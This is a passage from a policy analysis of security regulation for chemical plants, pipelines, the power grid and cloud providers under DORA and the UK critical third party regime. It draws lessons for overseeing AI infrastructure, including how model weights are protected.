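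The programme started badly. DHS approved no plans until 2012. The GAO estimated in 2013 that reviewing the remaining plans could take another seven to nine years, though DHS then simplified its procedures and cleared the backlog much sooner. In April 2013 a fire and explosion at a fertiliser warehouse in West, Texas, killed 15 people. The company held far more ammonium nitrate than the reporting threshold but had never told DHS, so the site was not in the programme. An inspection might not have prevented the fire, but the case showed that officials could easily miss a site when they relied on companies to report themselves.

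DHS officials have said that more than 3,000 sites left the high-risk group by reducing, replacing or removing their dangerous chemicals. This may be the programme's best result, because chemicals that are no longer on a site cannot be stolen from it. Some of the danger may have moved to the roads, since a company could keep its stock below the threshold by taking more frequent deliveries.

In 2018 the GAO looked for evidence of the programme's effect and found that DHS was tracking the security measures that sites had added, but not how much those measures had reduced the sites' vulnerability. A site could count as improved whether it had replaced a broken fence or bought an unnecessary camera. The GAO recommended that DHS measure the reduction in vulnerability.

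The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) programme ended before anyone settled the question. Congress had extended it four times with support from both parties but never made it permanent, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) describes how the bill then stalled in the Senate, where Senator Rand Paul's objection prevented a quick vote. The senators left for the summer and the programme's legal authority expired. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reports that officials from the regulated industry joined lawmakers in warning of the danger.

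CISA can no longer inspect chemical sites, require them to report their chemicals or enforce the security plans it approved, according to its *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*. It offers voluntary help instead. Bloomberg Law's *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap* (2023) reports that the government also stopped checking people with access to the chemicals against its terrorist watch list. Kelly Murray, then head of CISA's chemical security work, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the country had no chemical security regulation for the first time in 15 years.

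Researchers cannot readily measure the inspections' effect by comparing sites before and after the lapse in July 2023, because the inspections were also the source of the data. Nobody now visits the sites to record whether the fences are intact and the plans still in use.

### Pipelines

Until 2021, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) relied on voluntary guidelines for pipeline security. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that the TSA's pipeline security staff had fallen from 14 people to one in 2014 and then partly recovered. Operators of at least 34 of the 100 most critical pipeline systems had identified no critical facilities.

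In May 2021 criminals entered Colonial Pipeline's business network using the password to an old remote-access account that had no second login step. Colonial shut down its pipeline, which carried about 45 percent of the fuel used on the East Coast, for about five days and paid a ransom of $4.4 million. The TSA had invited the company to a voluntary security review the year before, and Colonial had put it off.

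The TSA issued its first directive within three weeks. Operators had to report cyber incidents within 12 hours, appoint a coordinator and compare their practices with the guidelines. A second directive, in July 2021, listed detailed technical measures, including deadlines for software updates. The TSA initially kept the text of this directive secret. Operators complained that the measures suited office computers better than pipeline controls. Updating a control system may require stopping the equipment, and an untested update can make the equipment behave dangerously.

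In July 2022 the TSA replaced the list with four outcomes:

- control systems and business networks are separate enough that one can keep running if an attacker gets into the other
- only authorised people and devices can reach critical systems
- the operator can detect an intrusion and respond to it
- the operator reduces the risk from systems that lack the latest security updates, starting with the most dangerous gaps

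The first outcome speaks directly to the Colonial case, where the company stopped a pipeline because of an attack on its office network.

Each operator proposes its own plan for meeting the required outcomes. Once the TSA approves the plan, the operator must follow it, and inspectors check whether it has, which is easier than observing the outcomes themselves. A weak plan can still pass if the official who reads it knows less than the company that wrote it. In 2023 the TSA also began requiring operators to assess every measure over three years and rehearse parts of their response plans each year.

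There is little public evidence of the results because the TSA doesn't publish what its inspectors find. The DHS inspector general concluded in 2023 that the agency needed to track more carefully whether operators were carrying out the directives, and to follow up when they weren't. The TSA issued the directives under emergency powers and has renewed them a year at a time. In November 2024 it proposed permanent rules that would cover pipelines and railways.

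### What the records can prove

Reported violations can rise while security improves. For example, companies in a region might commit 1,000 violations in one year, then notice and report 400 of them. If they commit 800 four years later but notice and report 600, reports have risen by 50 percent, as they did in the western grid, while violations have fallen by a fifth. The same rise in reports could also mean that companies are noticing no larger a share of violations than before and security has got worse.

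A fall in recorded violations is just as ambiguous, because companies may have become safer or better at preparing files for auditors. PolicyRisk's summary puts the paperwork for the CIP standards at about 833,000 hours a year, or some 560 hours for each organisation. Some of that work is useful, because a company can't protect equipment missing from its inventory. But auditors still need to check whether a well-documented test was run properly.

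Auditors could separate the two explanations by checking independently of the company. Ecologists use a similar method to count animals they can't see. If the company's own checks found some faults, and auditors who haven't seen the company's list look for themselves, then

total faults ≈ company's finds × auditors' finds ÷ finds in common.

If the company found 40 faults and the auditors found 30, 20 of which were already on the company's list, the estimated total is about 60. The company found about two-thirds of these, and about ten remain that neither found. Repeating the comparison each year would show whether the number of faults had changed or only the number reported. The estimate is probably too low, because well-hidden faults tend to escape both searches.

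Counts of attacks are even less helpful. NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025) records only 16 reports from 2021 to 2024, half of them in 2022. None involved an actual compromise or disruption serious enough to meet NERC's definition of a "reportable" incident. In one of the three cases from 2024, repeated login attempts locked about 20 staff accounts and kept the IT help desk busy. There was only one report in 2025, the fewest on record, according to RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026).

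Companies reported one attempted attack on the grid that year, but the true number may differ because they have some freedom to decide what counts as an attempt. NERC is working on a minimum expectation for what they report. When it takes effect, reports will probably jump even if attackers' behavior doesn't change.

Serious attacks are too rare to judge audits by comparing the number of attacks over time. If audits halved the frequency of attacks, from one every five years to one every ten, a decade without audits would average two attacks and a decade with them would average one. Yet about 39 percent of the time, the audited decade would have at least as many attacks as the other by chance. Criminals may also turn to hospitals if audits make power companies harder to break into, and the electricity figures would then improve without the country becoming safer.

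The best evidence on inspections comes from harms that happen often enough to measure, such as workplace injuries. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared workplaces in high-risk industries that California safety inspectors had chosen at random with similar workplaces they had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent more. This shows that inspections can change what companies do even when inspectors come rarely. The evidence applies less directly to security, because spies, unlike accidents, look for workplaces that inspectors have missed.

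The electricity, chemical and pipeline regimes have no comparable experiment. Their records show that companies have more controls than when the rules took effect, and that outsiders find faults that company staff overlooked. The nuclear exercises also provide direct evidence of how sites perform against an attacker, but only the kind of attacker the NRC describes. A pass is much weaker evidence that a site could stop an attacker with more people or better weapons.

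### What could carry over to AI infrastructure providers

Three of the four regimes had problems when they let companies identify their own critical assets or report themselves. Grid companies, pipeline operators and the Texas fertiliser company all had less to do if they reported nothing. Under the EU's DORA, banks similarly decide which of their own contracts to label critical, so regulators have reason to check those labels against other evidence.

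The grid's later criteria suit AI infrastructure better. They add up everything that one control centre can reach, so 500 small generators count as one large risk. An AI provider could own 50 data centres, each below a size threshold, and manage them all through one login system. A regulator that counted by site would miss the combined risk. The rule that companies must ignore their backups also looks sensible for cloud companies, since a single flaw defeated all three copies of AWS's address software in October 2025. It would be too strict for measuring harm to customers, because a bank with a working second supplier is safer.

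FERC's difficulty with the cloud is a practical reason to audit providers directly. One inspection of a provider could serve hundreds of grid companies, though NERC would have to change its standards to accept that kind of evidence.

Simulated attacks could also work for AI infrastructure providers, as long as the regulator chooses the scenarios. The RAND security levels already describe different attackers, as the design-basis threat does for a nuclear plant. A target set for a cloud company might be the smallest group of keys and accounts that would let an intruder read every customer's data. Providers could also keep a second security team on normal duty during the test, as nuclear plants do, so that a real intruder can't take advantage of the exercise. That would be hard for a young GPU cloud with few security staff. The three-year interval between exercises would be too long for any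 provider, because cloud software changes so often.

The pipeline directives are a model for regulating equipment that companies understand better than the regulator does. The TSA set the outcomes operators had to achieve, approved each operator's plan and then inspected against it. A regulator of AI providers could oversee the protection of model weights in the same way, but it would need staff who can recognise a weak plan, and it would have to review plans again whenever the hardware changes.

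Electricity regulation also usefully separates information sharing from enforcement. NERC runs a centre where more than 1,900 organisations share information about threats, and Ball (2025), in testimony to Congress, described it as isolated from NERC's enforcement work to maintain trust. Sharing is voluntary, so companies would probably stop if each warning could lead to a fine. An AI regulator could run a similar centre for near misses, which the law rarely requires companies to report. However, this separation may keep officials who could act on a dangerous weakness from hearing of it.

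Other features depend on the physical nature of the sites:

- **Licences:** The NRC can threaten to shut a plant because no reactor may run without its permission. Most AI providers need no such licence, and switching off a large cloud would cause the very harm that the regulator wants to prevent.
- **Thresholds:** A tonne of chlorine is as dangerous today as it was in 2007. Training compute is a much less stable measure of danger, so a regulator would have to keep revising the threshold.
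- **Location:** FERC advises grid companies to keep their contractors' staff, equipment and data within the continental United States. The largest cloud companies run their services with engineers in many countries, and often sell that round-the-clock cover as an advantage.
- **Guards:** A nuclear plant can concentrate its defence on one site and a few routes in. An attacker can try to reach a cloud's management system from anywhere, often with a valid customer account.

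Sites left the chemical programme's high-risk group by keeping less of the dangerous material, an approach that doesn't depend on location. A model developer could likewise keep fewer copies of its weights in fewer places. If a provider's duties became lighter as it kept fewer copies, it would have a financial reason to delete unneeded ones. Auditors would have to search for forgotten copies, because a file is much easier to duplicate and hide than a tank of chlorine.

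The chemical inspection programme lapsed because its law had an expiry date and the Senate was busy, even though nearly every House member who voted supported the inspections. AI changes fast, so lawmakers may reasonably want to revisit its rules. They could require a formal review every few years but keep the duties in force until Congress votes to change them. A provider would then gain nothing by delaying an expensive repair in the hope that the law would expire first.

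## Penalties, costs and enforcement across borders

An inspection improves security only if the firm repairs what the inspectors find. Most firms do, but regulators need a way to deal with those that refuse. EU overseers can financially penalise a designated supplier for withholding documents, but not for leaving a fault unrepaired. British financial regulators can order a repair but can't fine a firm that ignores the order. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would introduce large fines for cloud companies and data centres, whether or not banks use them.

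### When a firm refuses a repair

Suppose inspectors tell the hypothetical provider with 10,000 servers to remove an old login method from the 200 servers that control the rest. The provider refuses because several large customers still run software that needs it.

In the EU, the inspectors' demand is only a recommendation, which the provider can reject if it explains why. If the explanation is inadequate, the text of DORA on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, normally requires the lead overseer to name the provider publicly, and national regulators warn the banks that use it. If a bank does too little about the risk, its regulator can warn that an order may follow within 60 days. As a last resort, the regulator can order the bank to end the contract, or to suspend the service until the provider has dealt with the risk.

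The pressure therefore reaches the provider through its customers. Member states set their own penalties for banks that break DORA, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) found that the maximum amounts differ considerably. So a bank in one country may have much more reason than a bank in another to press the same provider.

Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, each of Britain's three financial regulators can direct a critical third party to do something or to stop doing it. A direction normally takes effect once the time for an appeal has passed, but the regulator can make it take effect immediately if it reasonably considers that necessary. A provider that obeys a direction meant to reduce a threat to the financial system is immune from claims for damages. If such a direction required a provider to shut off an old login, for example, customers whose software stopped working couldn't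 sue for damages.

If the provider disobeys, the regulators can publicly censure it or restrict its dealings with financial firms, but the act does not let them fine a critical third party. The regulators might be able to ask a court for an injunction, which another part of the act allows for breaches of its requirements. The act's right to claim damages when a firm breaks the regulators' rules does not extend to the critical third party rules.

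### How large the fines could be

DORA lets the lead overseer charge a provider up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day that it fails to comply, for at most six months. For a firm with $100 billion in annual turnover, the cap is

$100 billion ÷ 365 × 1% ≈ $2.7 million a day,

or about $500 million over six months. That is half a percent of a year's turnover, and the proportion is the same for a firm of any size. The overseer has to consider how serious the failure is, whether it was deliberate and how far the firm cooperated, so the real figure could be much lower. The provider also gets at least 30 days to comply before the payments can start.

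But the payments apply only when a provider refuses to supply information, submit to an investigation or inspection, or report on repairs. A provider that cooperates with every inspection and truthfully reports that it has not removed the old login owes nothing.

Even a firm that does owe the penalty might prefer paying it to handing over the documents. If they would reveal a fault that costs $800 million to repair, paying for the full six months would save the firm $300 million, as long as nothing else followed. Other consequences are likely, though. The overseer normally has to publish the penalty, and if the firm blocks an inspection, national regulators may tell banks to end their contracts with it. For a large provider, losing those customers is probably a more serious threat than the penalty.

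The British bill would allow much larger fines. Gowling WLG's *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* gives the maximum as the higher of £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover for serious breaches, and the higher of £10 million or 2 percent for lesser ones. In some circumstances a regulator could also charge up to £100,000 a day while a breach continues.

| Regime | What the firm has done | Most that a firm with $100 billion in turnover could pay |
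|---|---|---|
| DORA | Withheld information, blocked an inspection or failed to report on repairs | About $2.7 million a day and $500 million in all |
| DORA | Rejected a recommendation | Nothing, but its customers may have to leave |
| UK critical third party regime | Broken a rule or direction | Nothing, but regulators can censure it or restrict its sales |
| UK bill | Committed a serious breach | $4 billion |
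| UK bill | Committed a less serious breach | $2 billion |

The EU's AI Act falls between the two, with fines of up to 3 percent of turnover for developers of general-purpose models.

The fixed amounts in the bill matter most to small firms. A GPU cloud with £50 million in turnover could face a fine of £17 million, or 34 percent of a year's sales, because the fixed amount exceeds 4 percent of turnover for any firm with turnover below £425 million. For large firms, the size of the fine depends heavily on which sales count. According to Mondaq, ministers expect to define "undertaking" in later regulations. If the definition covers a whole corporate group, a fault in AWS could lead to a fine based partly on Amazon's retail sales.

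Regulators rarely impose fines near these limits. In 2019 the UK's data-protection regulator announced that it intended to fine British Airways £183 million over a theft of customers' data. After hearing the airline's arguments and allowing for the pandemic, it fined the company £20 million.

### Whether a ban is credible

The strongest British sanction is a notice that stops a provider from serving financial firms. The notice can bar the provider from selling services or the firms from buying them, apply only to new contracts, or attach conditions to a service. Regulators can also set different terms for different services and customers.

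The legal test makes a complete ban very hard to use. The Treasury designates a firm because disruption to its services could threaten the financial system, but regulators can ban the firm only if the ban would not threaten the system's stability or confidence in the system. Cutting every British bank off from AWS would be the kind of disruption that justified designating it. The provider therefore knows that the regulator is unlikely to impose a complete ban.

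EU law has a milder form of the same problem. Regulators must consider whether suspending a service would endanger a bank's operations, and must give the bank enough time to move. Less than 1 percent of British customers change cloud provider each year, so there is little evidence of how long a move would take.

Britain's removal of Huawei from its 5G networks gives some idea of how long it can take to replace an infrastructure supplier. In July 2020 the government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of that year and to remove what they had already installed by the end of 2027. Operators got seven years even though Ericsson and Nokia were already selling replacements.

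In August 2026 the UK government proposed a new power for essential services that could include a ban on buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). The proposal targets vendors connected to hostile states. The power would be easiest to use against a vendor with few British customers, whereas hyperscalers have many.

A narrower ban, covering only new business, is more believable. Suppose a provider sells £500 million of services a year to British financial firms and expects sales to grow by 30 percent, roughly the recent rate for the British cloud market. A one-year ban would cost it up to £150 million in sales, and no bank would lose a service it already uses. But much of a cloud company's growth comes from customers using more under existing contracts. Extending the ban to this growth would hurt the provider more, but it could leave a bank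 short of capacity on a busy day.

Regulators can make the threat of a ban more credible by helping customers prepare to switch suppliers. If enough banks have rehearsed moving their payment systems, a regulator could ban one service without stopping wage payments. The Bank of England survey found that only a minority of firms had tested an exit plan for their cloud suppliers, so for now the power to direct a provider is probably more useful than the power to ban it. The FCA's *Critical Third Parties (Statement of Policy Relating to Disciplinary Measures) Instrument 2024* (2024) brought the FCA's policy on censures and bans into force in January 2025. The first designations came only in July 2026, so the powers have almost no track record.

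### What oversight costs and who pays

DORA requires designated firms to cover all of the lead overseer's necessary spending, including on joint examination teams and outside experts. Each firm's fee must be proportionate to its turnover. If oversight of the 19 firms cost a hypothetical €30 million a year, a firm with 30 percent of their combined relevant turnover would pay about €9 million. Penalty payments go into the EU's general budget, so the overseer does not gain financially by imposing them.

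The British bill would also let regulators recover their full costs. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, they could levy periodic charges on everyone they regulate or invoice a firm for work on its case. A firm's periodic charge need not match the work the regulator does on it. A well-run data centre may therefore pay part of the cost of supervising a careless one, unless the regulator uses invoices for the difficult cases. Regulators would have to consult before starting a charging scheme and publish accounts of it.

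Compliance will probably cost firms more than the fees will. The UK government puts the bill's net direct cost to business at £137.7 million a year, which covers learning the rules, improving physical and cyber security, and rewriting contracts. Most of that falls on firms new to regulation, such as data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Cloud companies are already regulated, so they would mainly pay for extra incident reporting. The total equals about 1.3 percent of what British customers spent on cloud services in 2024, although many of the firms that would pay it are not cloud companies. The government still expects the bill to benefit business overall, and argues in its *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill impact assessment* that better defences will make the regulated firms less attractive to attackers.

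Estimates for a single firm are much rougher. In 2024 the GAO asked agencies and cloud companies what it cost to get a FedRAMP authorisation. The answers ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because the respondents counted costs differently.

No regulator sets cloud prices, so a provider can choose whether to pass these costs on. Most of the cost of an audit is fixed, so it doesn't rise when the provider rents out one more chip. A firm that already charges its most profitable price has little reason to change it when a fixed cost goes up, so its owners would bear most of the expense. Fees linked to turnover work more like a sales tax, which large technology companies pass on. When Britain introduced a 2 percent tax on digital services in 2020, Amazon raised its fees to British sellers by 2 percent and Google added 2 percent to the price of advertisements shown in Britain.

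Audit and compliance costs are tiny relative to the largest firms' turnover. If they came to $100 million a year for a firm with $100 billion in annual turnover, passing them on in full would add ten cents to a $100 bill. A GPU cloud with $200 million in turnover and $10 million in costs would need to raise its prices by 5 percent to do the same, and might lose customers to rivals that the regulator had not designated.

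### Entrenchment and rescue

The argument that audits protect incumbents rests on that difference in cost. The best evidence comes from the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites and found that their use of outside technology suppliers fell by 15 percent in the week after enforcement began in 2018. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent. Most of the effect faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

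The GDPR applied to nearly everyone, whereas designation can exempt small firms. But cautious banks might then treat the list of designated firms as a seal of approval. British rules forbid a designated firm to imply that the regulators endorse it, but they can't stop banks from using the list to choose suppliers. There's no sign of a large effect so far. In the year the EU published its list, Amazon's and Microsoft's shares of worldwide cloud spending fell, though Google's rose. These figures cover every industry and country, so they could easily hide a shift among European banks.

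A related fear is that designation implies the state will rescue the firm, so investors would lend to it more cheaply and its managers would take more risks. After the 2008 financial crisis, an American council of regulators designated several large non-bank companies as systemically important, and the companies did not treat the label as a benefit. MetLife, an insurer, sued and persuaded a court to overturn its designation in 2016. General Electric sold most of its finance business, and the council removed that business from its list, also in 2016.

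This evidence is only partly reassuring, because those companies faced much heavier duties than a cloud provider does. All four cloud companies accepted their British designations without contesting them. But a government would come under pressure to keep AWS running whether or not it had designated the company, because customers depend on it. Insolvency is also more likely at a GPU cloud that has borrowed heavily to buy chips than at Amazon. British rules already require designated firms to plan for an orderly end to their services. A regulator could also check that an administrator could keep the machines running for several months at the customers' expense, which would protect the service but not the shareholders.

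### Lists and reports as targets

Publishing a list of critical firms could tell attackers where to strike. This hardly matters for the hyperscalers, because it is well known that banks use them. A list reveals more about a company such as Form3, which few people outside the payments industry had heard of before the Treasury named it. The EU publishes company names but not the services or sites that banks rely on, which seems a reasonable compromise between full disclosure and Hong Kong's secret list.

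Audit reports are the more serious danger, because they describe faults that the firm may not have repaired yet. Two American cases show that government agencies can't be sure of protecting them:

- In January 2024 hackers broke into the system in which CISA kept chemical companies' vulnerability assessments and security plans. CISA had encrypted the data and found no evidence that the hackers took any. The inspection programme had ended six months earlier, but the files were still there.
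- In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, disclosed that intruders had been reading officials' emails. They had access for more than a year, and the emails included examiners' information about banks' finances. JPMorgan Chase and BNY reportedly cut back on what they sent the agency electronically.

A regulator can reduce the risk by leaving the technical details on the provider's premises, taking away only a summary, and deleting the rest after a re-check. Examiners then have less to compare with later visits, as at the Amazon site in 2019. Slow repairs also increase the risk. If a provider takes the full two years that the EU allows for complex repairs, a stolen report stays useful to an attacker for that long.

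### Delays to construction

How much security rules slow building depends on when the check happens. The invented provider's 80,000 chips, rented out around the clock at $2 an hour, would bring in

80,000 × 720 hours × $2 ≈ $115 million a month.

A rule that kept a finished site closed until an auditor approved it could cost the provider far more in lost sales than the audit. Neither DORA nor the British regime for critical third parties has such a rule. Both concern services that financial firms already use.

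Some security measures, such as separate cable routes or a walled-off area for the machines that hold model weights, are much cheaper to include before construction. An auditor could review the plans while the developer waits for electricity. In Britain that wait can run into the 2030s, so a review lasting a few months need not delay the project. Delay is a stronger objection where power is available at once and the builder is racing a competitor.

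### Reaching an American company

In July the Treasury designated subsidiaries of the four cloud companies, which the National Law Review lists by name. Microsoft's and Google's are Irish, Amazon's is from Luxembourg, and only Oracle's is British. The Treasury probably chose them because subsidiaries like these sign the contracts with British customers. Many of the engineers who could change a shared login system work for the parent company in the United States.

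The British act partly allows for this. Regulators can demand information from any member of the designated firm's corporate group, but they can direct only the designated firm. If they ordered Microsoft's Irish subsidiary to remove an old login and the American parent refused to change the software, the subsidiary would be in breach of an order it couldn't carry out alone. The parent would probably give way, since a restriction would put the subsidiary's revenue at risk.

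EU law goes further: financial firms may use a designated provider based outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. The overseer must work through that subsidiary and premises in the EU before it tries to inspect anything abroad. If the provider or a foreign government blocks an inspection, the overseer bases its decision on the documents it has and takes the missing inspection into account in its recommendations. The provider can reject those recommendations too, so the final pressure to comply again comes from its customers.

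Collecting a penalty from a hyperscaler should be easy, because a court could reach its offices, data centres and customers' payments in Europe. A European regulator would have a harder time with a small GPU cloud in Texas that has a few European customers. American courts generally don't enforce foreign governments' penalties, so the regulator could do little except tell those customers to leave.

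### Conflicting orders

Regulators in different jurisdictions may make conflicting demands about one shared system. If the British regulators ordered the immediate removal of the old login and the EU overseer recommended a slow withdrawal to protect hospitals that depend on it, the provider would have to run two versions of the software to follow both. DORA requires the overseer to limit disruption to customers outside finance as far as possible, but the British rules on critical third parties contain no similar duty. The British immunity from damages might not help if a German hospital sued in a German court.

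Disclosure rules are also likely to conflict. The US attorney general can let a listed company delay, on national security grounds, telling investors about a breach. The British bill would require a cloud company to notify affected customers as soon as reasonably practicable, and a notice sent to thousands of customers would make the breach public even if the US had allowed a delay.

The main attempt to manage such conflicts is the agreement that the three EU agencies and the three British regulators announced on 14 January 2026 and, according to Mayer Brown (2026), signed two days earlier. It covers information sharing and coordinated oversight, including during incidents, according to the Bank of England's *UK and EU regulators sign Memorandum of Understanding to strengthen oversight* (2026). Vixio's *UK–EU Agreement on Supervision of Critical Third Parties Set to Benefit PSPs* adds that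 it should reduce the risk of conflicting responses in a crisis, while payment firms stay responsible for managing their own suppliers. The two regimes remain legally separate, and under DORA the EU's arrangements for inspections abroad create no legal obligations. If the two sides disagreed about the old login, the agreement would give them a procedure for discussing it but would not appoint anyone to decide.

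Information sharing under the British bill may also be narrower than its drafters intended. The bill as introduced would let regulators share information with any foreign authority that does similar work. The government's October promise to share only with certain partners would leave out Singapore, which also regulates large cloud companies. The limit would protect firms' secrets but make it harder to respond jointly to an outage in Asia.

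### American objections

Eight of the nine firms on the British list belong to American groups, as do about half of the 19 on the EU list. American officials have complained for years that European technology rules single out American companies. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations that burden American firms. That December the US trade representative's office warned that European service companies, including SAP, Capgemini and Mistral, could face fees or restrictions in return.

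Those complaints were mostly about digital taxes, competition law and online content, not the supervision of suppliers to banks. The companies have responded mildly to the British regime. Claims Journal's *UK to Regulate Cloud Service Providers Microsoft, Google And Others* (2026) reports that Google Cloud said the regime could increase trust between all parties if regulators implemented it well and engaged with the industry. European officials can also reply that American firms dominate the list because they dominate the market, and that American bank regulators already examine banks' technology suppliers.

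A $4 billion penalty under the British bill would be much more provocative than a confidential recommendation, and British ministers might not want a regulator to impose one during trade talks. An audit of model weights would be even more sensitive, because it would give foreign officials a close look at how an American company protects technology that Washington treats as a strategic asset.

### Mutual recognition or separate audits

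Five companies are subject to both the EU and British regimes, and more countries may adopt similar ones. Under mutual recognition, each regulator would accept the other's audit as its own. For example, if each regulator runs 100 tests on a provider and 70 of them are the same, separate audits take 200 tests. If one regulator ran the 70 common tests for both, the total would fall to 130, or 35 percent fewer.

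The repeated tests have some value, though. If one audit has a 60 percent chance of finding a particular fault, two independent audits have an

1 − 0.4² = 84 percent

chance between them. The gain shrinks if both teams use the same methods or read the same documents.

Regulators in other industries have both relied on foreign regulators' checks and carried out their own. American and European medicines regulators accept each other's factory inspections, and since 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration has recognised the inspectorates of every EU member state. Aviation shows the danger of relying on another regulator's checks. The EU's aviation regulator used to rely heavily on American certification of Boeing aircraft. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, it carried out its own review and let the aircraft fly again in Europe in January 2021, two months after the American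 regulator had cleared it.

It would make sense for regulators to share audits of cloud companies' routine controls, such as backup power and door access, but to repeat tests of systems whose failure would affect every customer, such as login software. DORA leaves room for this, since the overseer may consider outside audit reports that a provider submits. The January agreement falls well short of recognition, but it could let the two sides plan visits together and compare findings.

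The EU lacks a partner in the United States, where its inspectors can visit a site only with the provider's consent. If European officials joined American regulators' examinations, they would see more than they could from Dublin or Luxembourg, and the US government would find it harder to describe the visits as an attack on American companies.
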